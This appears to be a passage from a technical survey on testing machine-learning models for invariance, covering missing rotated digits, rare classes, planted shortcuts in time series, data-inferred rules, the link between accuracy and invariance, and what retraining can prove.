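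In one experiment, researchers rotated handwritten digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and removed all the upright examples of one digit, such as 5, from the training data. The training data still contained 5s at the seven other angles and the nine other digits at every angle. The researchers trained three kinds of network, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the experiment for each digit. Accuracy on held-out images with the same mix of digits and angles as the training data was close to training accuracy, but it was far lower on the missing upright digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

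The test is unfair for 6 and 9, because an upright 6 looks like one of the upside-down 9s in the training data. But this affects only two of the ten digits, and more closely spaced angles improved accuracy for all three kinds of network. With eight angles, the nearest 5s in the training data are 45 degrees from upright, while with 36 they would be 10 degrees away.

Perin and Deny explain the result with a theory in which a very wide network classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images. An upright 5 has to resemble the tilted 5s more than it resembles other upright digits, so the network succeeds when the digits are distinct and the angles are close together. They conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning from nine digits that rotation is irrelevant and applying this to the tenth.

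The failure therefore has two causes, and either more data or a different design could remove it. *Latent Equivariant Operators* (2026) tested a different design. An ordinary network's accuracy peaked within the range of shifts it had trained on and fell sharply outside that range, while networks with a component that represents shifts stayed accurate on most combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts missing from the training data. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that the advantage of a built-in symmetry hardly shrank when up to 30% of the training labels contradicted that symmetry.

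### Common and rare classes

Many real data sets have thousands of examples of some classes and only a few of others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether invariances learned on common classes carry over to rare ones. They used images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 training examples of the most common character and 5 of the rarest. In one version of the data they rotated every image at random, in another they varied the brightness of the background, and in a third they thickened or thinned the strokes.

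They measured invariance by comparing the probabilities that a network gave each character before and after a further edit of the same kind. For all three edits, the networks were much less invariant on the rare characters. Showing the rare examples more often during training helped, but this repeated the same five images without adding new angles or backgrounds, and a large difference remained.

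Rare inputs may also be harder, so simply comparing them with common inputs can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by making 30 versions of each data set and randomly choosing which characters were common in each. In another control, every class had the same number of original images, and some classes were larger only because they had more edited copies. The trend remained, so the variety of edits mattered more than the number of different originals.

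Researchers often assume that model outputs are less reliable where training data is sparse. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026), for instance, bases its method on the assumption that separately trained models disagree most where examples are scarce. A tester can check this assumption by training several copies of a model from different seeds and comparing their violation rates on common and rare inputs.

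To try to repair this, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the variation in the whole data set, then used it to make new versions of the rare examples. This made the classifiers more invariant on rare characters but sometimes less invariant on common ones. With the best training method, it also raised accuracy on German traffic signs from 77% to 81%, but it did not improve accuracy on a collection of 8,142 species. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) later applied the same idea to backgrounds. It describes a method that pastes objects from rare classes onto backgrounds from common ones, so that a network does not associate a rare object with the few backgrounds in that class's examples.

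### Shortcuts

A network that associates a rare object with its background has learned a shortcut. More examples of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same misleading feature. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a shortcut by adding a small spike to the first point of every training series in one of two classes. They left the other class and the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a set of recorded human movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about what one would expect if the network assigned every series without a spike to the other class. The spike clearly affected results on at least 24 of the 40 data sets they tried.

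Test accuracy revealed the shortcut only because the test series had no spike. Without such clean data, a tester can add the spike to series from the other class and check that the predicted labels stay the same.

That test requires the tester to suspect the spike, so Ibarra and colleagues also devised a way to search for such features. For each point in a series, they calculate how strongly a small change there would affect the network's error, averaged over all the training series in a class. The score is the largest of these values divided by their sum. For a series of 100 points, it would be 0.01 if every point mattered equally and 1 if only one point mattered.

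With a threshold of 0.15, the method found the planted shortcut in 19 of the 24 affected data sets and raised no false alarms on the original versions. The margin was small, however, as the highest score for an original data set was 0.146, for series with only 24 points. Short series tend to score higher because each point has a larger share of the total, so using a single threshold for all lengths is risky. The method would also probably miss a shortcut spread over many points, such as a slight difference in the level of the whole series.

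### Rules inferred from the training data

If a model breaks a rule that its training data follow, a lack of examples is probably not the cause. *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that generates such rules automatically. A user chooses the quantities to measure, and the program finds limits that hold for 98% of the training data. In a set of street scenes, for example, it found that the aspect ratio of a box around a car should be between 0.07 and 2.77. These rules are usually not metamorphic relations, because they concern single outputs or batches of outputs, but they can also be used to test a model when nobody knows the right answer.

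State-of-the-art models broke many of the rules. A model that fills in missing values in hospital records broke its 35 rules about 158,000 times, or nearly 200 times per record. One rule limited a patient's score on a standard coma scale to a range that matches the accepted medical one, so any value outside it was wrong. For most rules, though, a violation doesn't prove that the model made an error, because 2% of the training data break the rule too. Calculating how far a model exceeds that 2% would also require the number of checks, not just the total number of violations.

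A gap in the training data could also explain the violations for street scenes. The researchers took the rules from one collection of photographs and tested the model on another, with artificial rain added. Cars have the same shape in the rain, but the training data may have lacked rainy pictures.

A rule inferred from data can also be a shortcut. One rule for financial news requires a sentence to be neutral if another model gives it a probability between 2.04% and 2.34% of being about fitness and health, and a probability in a certain range of being about news. Nothing about the task makes this true. A model that breaks the rule may have avoided learning a coincidence in the training data.

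### Accuracy, invariance and more data

If violations come from gaps in the data, models trained on more data should be more invariant. Deng and colleagues tested this as part of their comparison of 150 image classifiers. Their measure, effective invariance, gives a pair of images a score of 0 if the classifier assigns them different labels. If the labels match, the score is

EI = √(p × p′),

where p and p′ are the classifier's confidence in the label before and after the edit. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore give 0.6. A model's overall score is the average over the test images.

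The edits were quarter-turn rotations and the removal of colour. Across the 150 models, effective invariance correlated with accuracy at above 0.91 for rotation and 0.84 for colour, both on ordinary test images and on several harder sets, such as sketches. Models trained on more images tended to score higher on both measures.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because accurate models cannot often break a true invariance. The correlation also depends on how one measures invariance. When Deng and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, the correlation had a strength of 0.86 on ordinary images but at most 0.30 on three harder sets. On the harder sets, counting matching labels gave a weaker correlation than effective invariance, and confidence alone did not predict accuracy well.

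Another explanation is general model quality. The 150 models differ in size, design and training method as well as in data, so a better model may be both more accurate and more invariant without either property causing the other. A correlation across many models can even reverse within groups of similar models, an effect called Simpson's paradox. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) describes a case among models submitted to a competition.

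Comparing models with the same design avoids some of these problems. Deng and colleagues compared 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained using various forms of data augmentation with 3 trained on additional real images. They concluded that additional data seemed to help more than augmentation, especially on the ImageNet-A dataset, but described this as an initial observation.

The three models have an advantage on ImageNet-A that is unrelated to invariance. The dataset consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A new ResNet-50 trained on augmented copies of the same data is likely to make many of the same mistakes, while one trained on other images is more likely to avoid them. Two of the three models also learned partly from unlabelled images, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

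More data may also bring diminishing returns. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which tested image models on edits designed to fool them, found that robustness rises only with the logarithm of the amount of training data. If a tenfold increase in data brings some gain, another gain of that size requires a further tenfold increase. Model size and careful data selection mattered more than the training method.

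### What a repair can prove

The obvious way to test whether missing training data caused a model's violations is to add the missing cases, retrain the model and see whether the violations stop. However, added data can also reduce violations that had another cause. Peng and Nair retrained four kinds of power-grid model, replacing about half of the training examples with rewritten versions of the same grids. For one model, the average error on rewritten grids fell by 87%, which looks like strong evidence that the model had lacked such examples.

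Most of that gain arose because the added data had made the model tolerate a software mismatch. This model used the coordinates computed from the grid's connections, which the researchers had calculated on a graphics processor for training but on an ordinary processor for the tests, and the two gave different results. Switching the processor raised the original model's error on unedited grids from 0.0125 to 0.0885, but changed the retrained model's error by only 3%. For the other three models, the error on rewritten grids fell by 42%, fell by 1% and rose by 3%.

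The experiment with Japanese characters calls for similar caution. With varied backgrounds, the generated examples raised average accuracy per character from 42% to 50%, while unlimited examples with the true background changes raised it only to 44%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the missing backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the second network had also learned natural variation in the handwriting. With thickened and thinned strokes, the true edits did better than the generated ones, as expected if the problem were simply missing data.

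A fair test needs a control model that receives the same amount of extra data and training, but without the missing cases. The traffic experiment described earlier came close by comparing training samples of equal size with and without weekends.

Once developers train a model to satisfy a relation, a low violation rate shows that the training worked on that relation, but it is no longer independent evidence that the model handles the task well. Naik and colleagues adjusted their models during testing to break fewer of the inferred rules. For a model that predicts heart disease, violations fell by 38%, but AUROC, which measures how well the model distinguishes sick from healthy patients, rose only from 80.10% to 80.12%. For the hospital records, violations fell by 69% and the average squared error fell by about a third, so the rules did carry useful information there.

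In a student project, *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024) repeatedly tested image classifiers and retrained them on the kinds of edit they had failed. On CIFAR-10, the share of metamorphic tests passed rose from 75.75% to 84.75% on average over four training methods, while accuracy, measured as how often the right label was among the model's top five, fell from 67.5% to 63.25%. With ten classes, random guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average pass rate stayed at 72.5%.

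One of the CIFAR-100 models passed every metamorphic test before any such retraining, but its accuracy was 6%, and guessing would give 5%. The experiments were also very small. The paper reports using 0.1% of each dataset, which would leave 12 test images, although the percentage may be a misprint.

Developers can hold out some edits for testing, just as they hold out data. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems written as text, which started at varied positions from 10 onwards. The best model was right on 96.7% of problems at position 16 and 99.3% at position 64, but only 22.3% at position 8 and 5.0% at position 0, which the training had left out.
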